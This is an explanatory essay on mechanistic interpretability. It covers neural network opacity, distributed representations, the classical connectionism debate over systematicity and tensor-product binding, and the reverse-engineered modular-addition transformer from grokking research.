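# Mechanistic interpretability and the symbolic redescription of neural networks

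## What does it mean to call a neural network subsymbolic and opaque?

Mechanistic interpretability is artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by finding the internal parts and steps that cause it. A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers choose its general layout but do not write its rules. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers stored inside it, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Whatever the network has learned is somewhere in those numbers, but they have no labels, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

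Ordinary software consists of symbols, which are discrete tokens that stand for things and combine by rules that depend on the tokens' form. In a payroll program, "salary" stands for a salary, and the program multiplies it by "tax_rate" wherever the code puts the two together. Computation in a neural network is subsymbolic because it operates on many numbers, none of which needs to stand for anything a person would name. The term dates from the 1980s, when the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended a "subsymbolic paradigm" for studying the mind.

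Much of mechanistic interpretability is an attempt at symbolic redescription, which means restating a network's computation as named variables and rules. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what the numbers in a network are and why seeing all of them is not enough to understand the network.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. A neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, then computes

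h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

The result, h, is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights, but the network computes new activations for each input. Neurons form layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure gives the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, computes the error as a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has one weight, w = 0.5, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2 and the desired output is 3. The network returns 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising w will lower the error. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.8 to 1.3, and the next output is 2.6. Training a large model adjusts all the weights together in this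 way, over a vast number of examples.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) distinguishes what programmers specify from what training produces. Programmers choose the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them, the function each neuron applies, the loss and the learning algorithm. Nobody can tell from these choices how the finished network gets from input to output. That depends on the structure the network learns during training, so an explanation has to recover that structure.

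Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network built for sequences. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into proportions, and blends in information from those positions in those proportions. The rest of the layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

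### The same task as a program and as a network

Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end of the hall and should be on when exactly one switch is on. A symbolic program can do this in one line: if switch a differs from switch b, turn the light on; otherwise turn it off. Each word in that line has a meaning, and anyone who wants different behaviour can see which word to change.

A network can do the same job with two neurons and an output. Write 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, and let

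h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

No part of this network corresponds to the word "differs", but with some thought a reader can still work out what the network does. The first neuron counts the switches that are on, and the second is active only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two when the second neuron is active. We will call this the counting network.

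A second network has the same number of neurons and gives the same answers by another route:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), output = h₁ + h₂.

Here one neuron detects that a is on without b, and the other detects that b is on without a. We call this the difference network. The table lists the activations of both networks. Its last row shows a case outside the original task, in which a and b are on dimmers set halfway.

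| Switches (a, b) | Counting network: h₁, h₂ → output | Difference network: h₁, h₂ → output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on the four ordinary inputs, so nobody could tell them apart from outside. On the dimmer setting, one turns the light fully on and the other leaves it off. Their mechanisms had always differed, but the difference affected their outputs only when the input was new.

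Both sets of weights are also tidier than training would normally make them. Multiplying the weights going into h₁ by 0.37 and dividing the weight coming out of it by 0.37 leaves every output the same. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary, and a layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. So a single weight has no fixed meaning, because what it contributes depends on the weights around it.

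### Local and distributed coding

Each neuron in the counting network has a job we can describe in words. Neurons in larger networks often don't, because of how those networks encode information. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, distinguishes two kinds of encoding. In a local code, each unit corresponds to one thing, such as a particular word or a letter in a sequence. In a distributed representation, a set of simultaneously active units encodes each input, and each unit can help encode several different inputs.

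Four units are enough to show the difference.

| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Under the local code, the second unit means "cat". Under the distributed code, the first unit is active for dog and cat, so "animal" would be a fair name for it. The second unit is active for dog and car, and English has no word for what those two share and the others lack. A researcher studying that unit alone would find it baffling, even though the full four-unit pattern identifies each item unambiguously.

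With four on/off units, a distributed code has sixteen possible patterns, while a local code can represent only four items. The distributed code is also more robust to damage. If the second unit fails, the local code for cat becomes a row of zeros, but the four distributed patterns remain distinct. However, the distributed code can be ambiguous when two items are present together. Adding the patterns for dog and truck gives 1 1 1 1, and so does adding those for cat and car, so the sum does not identify the pair. Real networks have graded activations and far more than four units, so they can use more elaborate codes. Under the superposition hypothesis, for example, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their codes overlap.

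### Why access to every number does not end opacity

AI3SD's 2022 talk *Interpreting opacity* starts from a puzzle. Leading designers of neural networks call their systems uninterpretable or opaque, even though they know the training data, the learning algorithm and everything that goes on inside the network.

Kästner and Crook, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, treat opacity as a lack of knowledge about a system's "epistemically relevant elements". By this they mean the robust patterns that underlie its behaviour and bear on what somebody wants to know. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and their purpose. Someone can have all of a network's weights and still find it opaque, because the list may contain none of the relevant elements in usable form. For example, someone given the six weights and one bias of the counting network, but not the explanation in terms of switches,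 can calculate every output and still not notice that the network counts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A complete trace of every multiplication and addition that led to an output is always available, but it is neither concise nor illuminating, and it doesn't help anyone understand why the network produced that output.

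A post in Communications of the ACM calls deep learning a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box" rather than a black box, and attributes its apparent mystery to failed attempts to force its results into familiar concepts. The objection to the phrase "black box" is fair, since anyone with a copy of the weights can inspect them. But the post also claims that people know exactly how deep learning works, which is true only of the general method. Someone can know that method perfectly and still be unable to say whether a given network counts switches or compares them.

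"Subsymbolic" and "opaque" are separate properties. The counting network is subsymbolic, yet a patient reader can understand it in a minute. No one could hold in mind a program made of a million nested if-then statements, even though every line is symbolic. Much of the opacity therefore comes from size alone. Distributed coding adds to it because a person cannot study the network one unit at a time, as one could study the entries in a very long telephone directory.

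Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave an early statement of the worry that knowledge stored in many numerical coefficients is hard to get at from outside and hard to reason about. It appeared in the epilogue they added in 1988 to *Perceptrons*, their mathematical study of simple networks. In a later essay, *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky judged purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well". He also criticized purely symbolic systems, which he thought could not represent the uncertain and approximate links that people use to form new hypotheses, and he wanted architectures that combined several kinds of representation. His criticism of how networks reason is separate from the worry about opacity, which concerns what people can find out about networks and would remain even if networks reasoned very well.

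### Opacity about how and opacity about what

A trained network can be opaque in two ways. It can be unclear how the network computes, meaning which steps lead from input to output and in what order. It can also be unclear what the network has learned, meaning which properties of the data its internal states track. The philosopher Florian Boge named these h-opacity (for "how") and w-opacity (for "what") in 2022, and Gim adopts the distinction in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*. Boge's h-opacity also covers the learning process.

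The hall light example shows that someone can know how a network computes without knowing what its units represent, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer has the formulas of the counting network but does not know that a and b are switches. She knows every step of the computation, but not that h₂ registers "both switches are on", because switches do not appear in the formulas. A colleague who watched h₂ while flicking the switches could learn what it stands for without knowing how the network uses it afterwards.

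Gim argues that many methods of explanation make a network's computation more visible but leave largely unresolved what the network has learned. If that is right, progress in seeing the computation is a poor guide to progress in understanding what was learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which applies ideas from the philosophy of mind to the field, distinguishes the *vehicle*, the internal state that carries a meaning, from its *content*, which is what that state stands for. In the example, h₂ is a vehicle and "both switches are on" is its content. In the technical literature, "feature" can refer to either, which makes it easy to mistake finding a vehicle for finding its content.

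*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) divides opacity slightly differently, into causal and semantic kinds. It defines a model as causally opaque to a user who cannot understand the inner causal structure of its decision-making, and as semantically opaque to a user for whom the features behind its decisions have no interpretable meaning. It adds that causal opacity depends partly on semantic opacity. This seems right, since a chain of causes is hard to follow when the user cannot tell what any step in it represents. Both definitions are relative to a user, so the same model could be opaque to a patient and clear to a radiologist.

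Humphreys calls the content side of the problem "representational opacity." *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports his reasoning that finding out what an implicit representation refers to requires drawing inferences, and that the methods for drawing them are often unknown for deep networks. Alvarado and Humphreys asked in 2017 whether some of these representations, which match no familiar linguistic concept, might be permanently unknowable. The lack of known methods does not settle their question, because methods can improve.

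*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "learning opacity", the difficulty of understanding how optimization produces a network, from "prediction opacity", which concerns the trained network. The paper attributes learning opacity to sensitive dependence on initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context, properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. A full history of how a network acquired its weights might well help to explain them, but most mechanistic work studies the trained network without that history, much as an anatomist can describe a heart without tracing its evolution.

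### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand. They repeat a comparison from Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, with reverse-engineering a compiled program, whose machine instructions are all visible but whose original variable names and comments are gone. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly hypothesize the missing premise that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Whether this holds for everything a network computes is an open question.

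Mechanistic interpretability began with work on vision models, and much of its early research appeared on blogs and forums. It developed alongside older methods that relate inputs to outputs. One of these, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results to show which parts of the input mattered most in that instance. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input's parts. Counterfactual explanations identify changes to the input that would have produced another decision, so a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have sufficed. Kästner and Crook grant that these methods work well for their limited purposes, but object that none of them reveals how a system's internal structure maps inputs to outputs, or how the system will behave in a new setting.

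Kästner and Crook's main illustration is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. An input-output method can highlight the label as the part of the image that mattered, but it cannot explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text. This makes the error easy to understand and lets us predict that other written labels will cause similar ones. The finding covers only a small part of CLIP's behaviour, but Kästner and Crook want an account of the functional organisation of whole models.

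Mechanistic researchers still need to study behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept the standard reason for looking inside a network, which is that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success does not reveal which one the network uses. But they call the contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioural" methods misleading at best. Researchers who intervene on a network, changing an internal value to see what follows, usually read the result off its behaviour. Carefully chosen edge cases can also reveal which algorithm a network uses, as when the half-set dimmers distinguished the counting network from the difference network without anyone inspecting a neuron.

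### Four tests of a symbolic redescription

A good redescription of a network as a set of named variables and rules should produce correct outputs and also do well on faithfulness, completeness, brevity and intelligibility.

A description of a network is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal computation as well as its output. "The light is on if the switches differ" correctly predicts the counting network's output on all four ordinary inputs, but neither neuron in that network compares the switches. "Count the switches that are on, and subtract two if both are" is faithful, and a researcher can confirm this by forcing h₂ to zero while both switches are on. If the description is correct, the subtraction should disappear and the output should rise from 0 to 2, which is what happens. The same intervention on the difference network changes nothing, because h₂ is already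 zero there.

A description's completeness is how much of the network's computation it covers. The rule "the output is the number of switches that are on" describes h₁ accurately but omits h₂, which is half of the neurons. It still gives the right answer on three of the four ordinary inputs, so its accuracy alone might make it look like a good description.

Brevity matters because a description as long as the network is no easier to use than the network itself. For a model with a billion weights, a trace of one output can contain a billion multiplications or more, and reading one per second would take over thirty years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations are compact and use the features the network has learned. If researchers can find those features, they may be able to shorten the trace without making it false.

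A description must also be intelligible to people, and a short one may not be. For example, a one-line rule applied to the distributed code for dogs and cars might begin "if the second unit is active", but a reader has no concept to attach to that condition. Since people have different concepts, a description may be intelligible only to a specialist.

These demands conflict. The full trace is perfectly faithful and complete, but it is far too long to use. A description like "the model predicts the next word" is short and plain because it leaves out nearly everything about how the model does it. Between those extremes, a researcher has to give up some of one quality to gain more of another, and how much they have to give up depends on the network.

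## What did the classical debate establish about distributed representations and symbols?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about symbolic redescription of the human mind in the 1980s and 1990s, when neural networks were tiny by current standards. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. Defenders of the classical view held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as a payroll program operates on "salary" and "tax_rate". Both sides knew that a network can produce rule-like behaviour, but they disagreed about whether the symbols used to describe that behaviour correspond to anything inside the network. The same question now arises for trained language models.

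### Exact laws for units, approximate rules for concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished following rules from using intuition. A novice solving a textbook physics problem applies rules one at a time, and a symbolic program is a natural model of this process. Rules stated in words suit novices because anyone can read them and a beginner can apply them with little experience. An expert's hunches and a native speaker's feel for grammar, by contrast, take long practice to develop, and people often cannot put them into words. Smolensky rejected the usual assumption that these intuitions consist of the same sort of rules, applied unconsciously.

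He proposed instead that the state of the intuitive system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and that an equation containing the weights determines how the list changes. Concepts people have names for, such as "coffee", have distributed representations. If so, he argued, a complete, formal and precise account of the system is generally feasible only at the level of units. An account in terms of concepts will leave out part of the processing, describe it loosely, or hold only under idealized conditions. We call this the approximation thesis.

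Smolensky compared a network's units and symbolic rules to quantum and classical mechanics. Newton's laws describe everyday objects very well but not exactly, and physicists can use quantum mechanics to explain when Newton's laws will work. Smolensky wanted a theory of units to explain when symbolic rules will work, without abolishing symbolic theories.

An ordinary computer can simulate any network, so an exact symbolic description always exists. But Smolensky argued that the symbols in such a program stand for activations and weights, not for the concepts people use to describe the task. The simulation is exact, but it is no more helpful than a full trace of every multiplication.

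### A network that seems to know Ohm's law

Smolensky's best example is a network he designed with Mary Riley to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. One group of units records whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. A second group stands for combinations of these changes that the laws of circuits allow. For example, "current unchanged, resistance up, voltage up" obeys Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). Knowledge of the law is spread over all the units for allowed combinations, and no single unit contains it.

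To get an answer from the network, an experimenter fixes the units that represent the known facts and lets the rest settle. These other units change their values hundreds of times, with random variation that gradually fades, and the network tends towards states with high "harmony", a measure of how well a state fits all the connections together. Each connection is a soft constraint, which other connections can outweigh. As the network settles, groups of units stabilize on parts of the answer in nearly the same order that a symbolic program would derive them.

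If the question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, it provably reaches that answer, so "the network obeys Ohm's law" describes it accurately. With less time, it sometimes makes mistakes. If the given facts contradict each other, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible, whereas a simple logical system might derive anything from the contradiction. These unusual inputs reveal that the constraints are soft, just as the half-set dimmers revealed how the counting network differs from the difference network.

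Smolensky more briefly describes another network, which has one unit for each of 40 features of rooms and connections based on people's descriptions of imagined rooms. Given a ceiling and an oven, it adds a coffee pot and a coffee cup but no computer or fireplace. The network has no unit for kitchens. It represents a typical room of a given kind as a combination of features with higher harmony than the combinations near it. Saying that the network has inferred a kitchen, or has a concept of one, is therefore a useful summary but doesn't describe a separate part of the network.

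These examples show that a network can appear to contain rules or concepts even though nobody put them there as separate parts. They are weaker evidence about what training produces, because the designers built the circuit laws into the first network by hand and calculated the second network's connections from survey data.

Smolensky gave a general reason to expect the laws for concepts to be only approximate. If every unit only adds up its weighted inputs, the effect of two patterns together is the sum of their separate effects, and the laws for concepts have the same form as the laws for units. Most useful networks also pass each sum through a nonlinear function, so the two sets of laws no longer have the same form. In the counting network, for instance, h₂ responds to the two switches together but to neither alone, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

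However, a nonlinear network can still have an exact description. The counting network is nonlinear, and its one-line description in terms of switches is exact. The approximation thesis is therefore best read as a prediction about large networks with distributed representations, and it might be true of only some of them. Smolensky presented it as a hypothesis about how minds work.

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy thought the idea of a subsymbolic level plausible enough to be worth exploring. He added in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that connectionism seemed to fix only the kind of brittleness that a system can reduce by drawing partial conclusions. It did not provide "elaboration tolerance", the ability to take in new information without being redesigned. Someone using written rules can add the sentence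 "this resistor has burnt out", but the circuit network has no obvious place to put it.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, agreed with connectionists that the mind has internal states that represent things, but disagreed about how those states are related. In a network, as they understood it, one representation can only excite or inhibit another. In a classical system, one representation can also be part of another, as the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". A part that itself represents something is called a constituent.

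Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This one operation works for every such expression, however long its parts are. The network has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, even though its label does, and erasing the labels would not change how the network runs. They also counted a system as classical only if the structure of its symbols caused its behaviour.

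Their main argument concerns systematicity, the tendency of mental abilities to come in related groups. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist who had memorized a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, because each phrase is a separate entry. Inference is also systematic. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". A network with a separate node for each sentence could make one inference and miss the other.

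We can state the argument in three steps:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. Constituent structure is the only known explanation of systematicity.
3. So a network either lacks constituents and cannot explain thought, or has them and merely implements a classical system.

### Does each step hold?

The first step is convincing for people who speak a language, at least for simple sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to animals, where they had less evidence. They thought it would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the reverse, and they were "prepared to bet" that animal minds don't usually work this way. We can't assume that an artificial network is systematic. A trained network might handle "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" correctly but still fail with names that appeared in only one position during training.

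The second step is weaker, because constituents make systematicity easy to achieve but do not guarantee it. A symbolic program could build sentences from one list of subjects and a separate list of objects. If "John" is only on the first list and "the girl" is only on the second, the program can produce "John loves the girl" but not the reverse. It has constituents and rules but is not systematic. To explain systematicity, the classical theorist must add the assumption that the same phrases can fill both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never distinguish the internal structure of subject phrases from that of object phrases. This evidence supports the assumption for children, but the assumption does not follow from the use of symbols.

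Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that a connectionist might build networks in which every node for "John loves the girl" comes with a node for "the girl loves John". They replied that a theory must describe a mechanism that produces systematicity, not just stipulate it. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to the program with two lists.

The third step is a dilemma, which the philosopher Brian McLaughlin restates in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a "language of thought", an internal code with the structure of a language, it is not an alternative to the classical theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks,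 so the main disagreement could not be about the use of structure.

The approximation thesis also suggests a position between the two horns. A network might have something like constituents that behave as symbols in most conditions but not in others. Smolensky explained the idea with an example that Pylyshyn had suggested. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee, but it includes features such as "brown liquid with curved sides" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain", which belong to coffee in a cup. Doing the same with a can or a tree would leave a different pattern. These patterns for coffee resemble one another, and Smolensky thought that the resemblance lets them play much of the role that an identical symbol plays in a classical system.

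Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that resemblance is not enough for reasoning. The inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meaning changes slightly between rabbits and Ferraris, a theorist has to say how similar the meanings must be for the conclusion to follow, and nobody had done so. This is a serious problem for any code in which context changes every pattern, though it is less serious if a network can keep the part of a pattern that matters for an inference constant while other parts vary.

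Smolensky wrote that "merely implementing" a symbolic system would be a "genuine defeat" for the research he thought many connectionists were pursuing. But it would be very good news for a researcher trying to understand a trained network, because the network would have an exact symbolic description.

Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a classical machine does not need to store its rules as text, because a designer can build them into the wiring. Only the data that the rules operate on must have explicit structure. Finding no written rules in a network's weights is therefore not evidence against a symbolic description. It is more useful to look at the activations, to see whether they have parts that play the role of symbols, and at the weights that act on them.

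### Binding names to roles with tensor products

A representation of "John loves Mary" has to record who loves whom. Linking a value to the role it fills is called binding. If a network adds a pattern for John to a pattern for Mary, the total is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, just as dog plus truck gave the same total as cat plus car.

Fodor and Pylyshyn showed why the proposal to use a single feature for each combination of person and role, such as "John-agent", fails. The features "John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient" fit the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but they fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. More specific features, such as "John-who-loves-Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but a system would need about as many of them as a language has sentences. And although the labels "John-agent" and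 "John-patient" share a word, the features have nothing in common, so being able to represent one would not make a system able to represent the other.

In 1990 Smolensky published a method that avoids this problem. It represents each name (the "filler") and each role as a list of numbers, and binds them with an operation called the tensor product, written ⊗. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. Let John be J = (1, 1) and Mary be M = (1, −1). Let the role of lover be r₁ = (1, 1) and the role of beloved be r₂ = (1, −1). Then

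J ⊗ r₁ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and M ⊗ r₂ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]],

where each inner pair of brackets is a row of the grid. Adding the two grids gives the representation of "J loves M":

J ⊗ r₁ + M ⊗ r₂ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]].

The same procedure with the names exchanged gives [[2, 0], [0, −2]] for "M loves J". The two sentences now have different representations, although they use the same fillers and the same roles. (The example leaves out "loves". Including it would take a third role and longer role lists.)

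The four numbers in the grid are the activations of four units, and no unit is reserved for John or Mary. The 2 in the top left corner is 1 from John's binding plus 1 from Mary's, and the 0 beside it is 1 plus −1. We can still recover the name that fills a role by multiplying each number in a row by the corresponding number for that role, adding the products in each row, and halving each sum.

| Sentence | Activations | Lover (read with r₁) | Beloved (read with r₂) |
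|---|---|---|---|
| J loves M | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | (2, 2) ÷ 2 = J | (2, −2) ÷ 2 = M |
| M loves J | [[2, 0], [0, −2]] | (2, −2) ÷ 2 = M | (2, 2) ÷ 2 = J |

The method works because the role vectors are at right angles. Multiplying r₁ by r₂ entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, so reading with one role removes everything bound to the other. Multiplying r₁ by itself in the same way gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the answer has to be halved.

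If the roles overlap, this way of reading makes errors. If r₂ is (1, 0) instead, "J loves M" becomes [[2, 1], [0, 1]]. Reading it with r₁ and halving now gives (1.5, 0.5), which is John plus half of Mary. Reading with (0, 1) corrects this and returns exactly J. But if a network has more roles than there are numbers in each role list, it cannot separate them all. The approximation thesis then becomes a matter of degree, because a description in terms of names and roles can be exact, slightly wrong or badly wrong, depending on the geometry of the code.

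Tensor products can also represent sentences inside sentences, because the grid for one sentence can fill a role in a larger one. This keeps "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" separate. The number of units needed grows quickly with depth. With 100 numbers for each name and 10 for each role, a single binding takes 1,000 units, and three nested levels take 100,000.

### Are the constituents really there?

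In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin defined a classical constituent as something that must be present whenever the whole is present. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has to write "John". But a network can be in the state [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which can be built from the vector (1, 1), without being in the state (1, 1) anywhere. They argued that constituents that are not present cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why the system behaves systematically. They also argued that showing a network can be systematic is not enough, because a theory of the mind should explain why minds have to be systematic, and someone could wire a network with tensor products to handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

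Classical systems also fail the demand that systematicity be unavoidable, as the program with two word lists shows. The objection about causes is harder to answer, because no part of the grid is J. The grid alone does not determine the constituents either, because the activations [[2, 0], [0, 2]] also equal (2, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 2) ⊗ (0, 1), a sum of two bindings that involve neither J nor M.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder clarified the disagreement in the same year by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality, or ways of building a complex representation from simpler ones. In *concatenative* compositionality, the complex representation contains the simpler ones, as a written sentence contains its words. In *functional* compositionality, it need not contain them, but there are general and reliable procedures for building it from the simpler ones and for recovering them. Tensor products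 are compositional only in the functional sense.

The logician Kurt Gödel's code for formulas works in a similar way. If the words are numbered John = 1, loves = 2 and Mary = 3, the code uses these numbers, in the order the words appear, as exponents of 2, 3 and 5. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. The digits of 2,250 do not contain a symbol for John, but factoring the number into primes recovers the sentence.

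Van Gelder's distinction shows that a representation can have structure without the kind of parts that Fodor and McLaughlin required. But being able to decode that structure does not show that the system uses it. If the numbers 2,250 and 360 encode who loves whom, a shop's till can still add them without using that information. Constituents can help explain what a network does only if its later operations depend on them.

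Tensor products can meet this condition. To turn "J loves M" into "M loves J", a network only has to change the sign of the right-hand column, which turns [[2, 0], [0, 2]] into [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. The same operation works for any two names, because changing the sign of the second number in r₁ gives r₂, and vice versa. The network therefore responds to the structure of the sentence without ever extracting the individual names.

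Smolensky's answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, which he set out most fully in 1995, relied on this kind of case. He accepted that activations and weights cause the network's behavior, but argued that fillers and roles are still needed to explain what it computes. Someone who knew only that the network changes the sign of two numbers could predict every output, but would not know why the output is always the reversed sentence. Fodor still rejected the solution in another reply in 1997.

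Smolensky seems right about explanation. Unlike a list of sign changes, the rule "exchange the lover and the beloved" covers every pair of names and describes what the operation accomplishes. The fillers can also be causes if it is enough that changing a filler changes the result predictably, but not if a cause has to be a separate physical part.

### What researchers could test once they could open networks

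Smolensky chose the fillers and roles in his examples, so he knew where to find them, but training a network does not reveal which ones it uses. In 1988 he had already recommended analysing the internal units of trained networks, in the hope of finding general principles of how networks represent things. Researchers built many other networks in answer to the systematicity challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) concluded that it was generally unclear whether they met it. The challenge was still the subject of an MIT Press volume, *The architecture of cognition*, in 2014.

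Researchers with access to trained networks can test several parts of the dispute. They can measure how systematic a network is by training it on names in some positions and testing it on the same names in other positions. They can also look for a procedure that recovers fillers from activations, and finding one would be evidence of functional compositionality. It would not prove that the network uses the fillers, as the example of the till shows, but researchers can test whether it does by intervening on the network.

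Suppose researchers think that a network represents "J loves M" as [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and want to replace John with Bill, whose list is B = (1, 0). They subtract J ⊗ r₁ from the activations and add B ⊗ r₁, which gives [[2, 0], [−1, 1]]. Reading this grid with r₁ returns Bill, and reading it with r₂ still returns Mary. If the network now answers "Bill" when asked who loves Mary, and still answers "Mary" when asked whom Bill loves, its later steps treat the lover as a separate variable. If both answers change, or neither does, the proposed description is wrong. Researchers have since run similar experiments on trained language models.

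The same experiments can test the approximation thesis quantitatively. Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to fail when inputs are unusual or time is short. Researchers can count how often a symbolic description correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on a trained network, and identify the inputs on which it fails. Its accuracy may differ between tasks within the same network.

Other parts of the dispute remain philosophical. Measurements cannot settle whether a constituent must be a physical part of the whole, or whether a theory of mind must make systematicity unavoidable. A result about language models would not settle how human thought works, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. A separate question, which William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised in 1990, is whether a network that stores everything in one set of weights has individual beliefs at all.

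## Has any trained network been fully translated into an algorithm?

To test the classical debate on a trained network, researchers need one whose internal variables they can name. One of the most thorough attempts is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm a small transformer learned for adding numbers modulo 113. Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, the count starts again from 0 after 112.

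### The network that adds on a circle

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". A memorized table has no entries for new pairs, so the network must have learned a more general method.

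The method places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 1 to a number therefore moves it k/113 of a full turn. The computation has four steps:

1. The network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of the two numbers on the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Full turns drop out, as they should in modular addition.
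3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn these coordinates into cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower if it is not.
4. The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results, giving each frequency its own weight.

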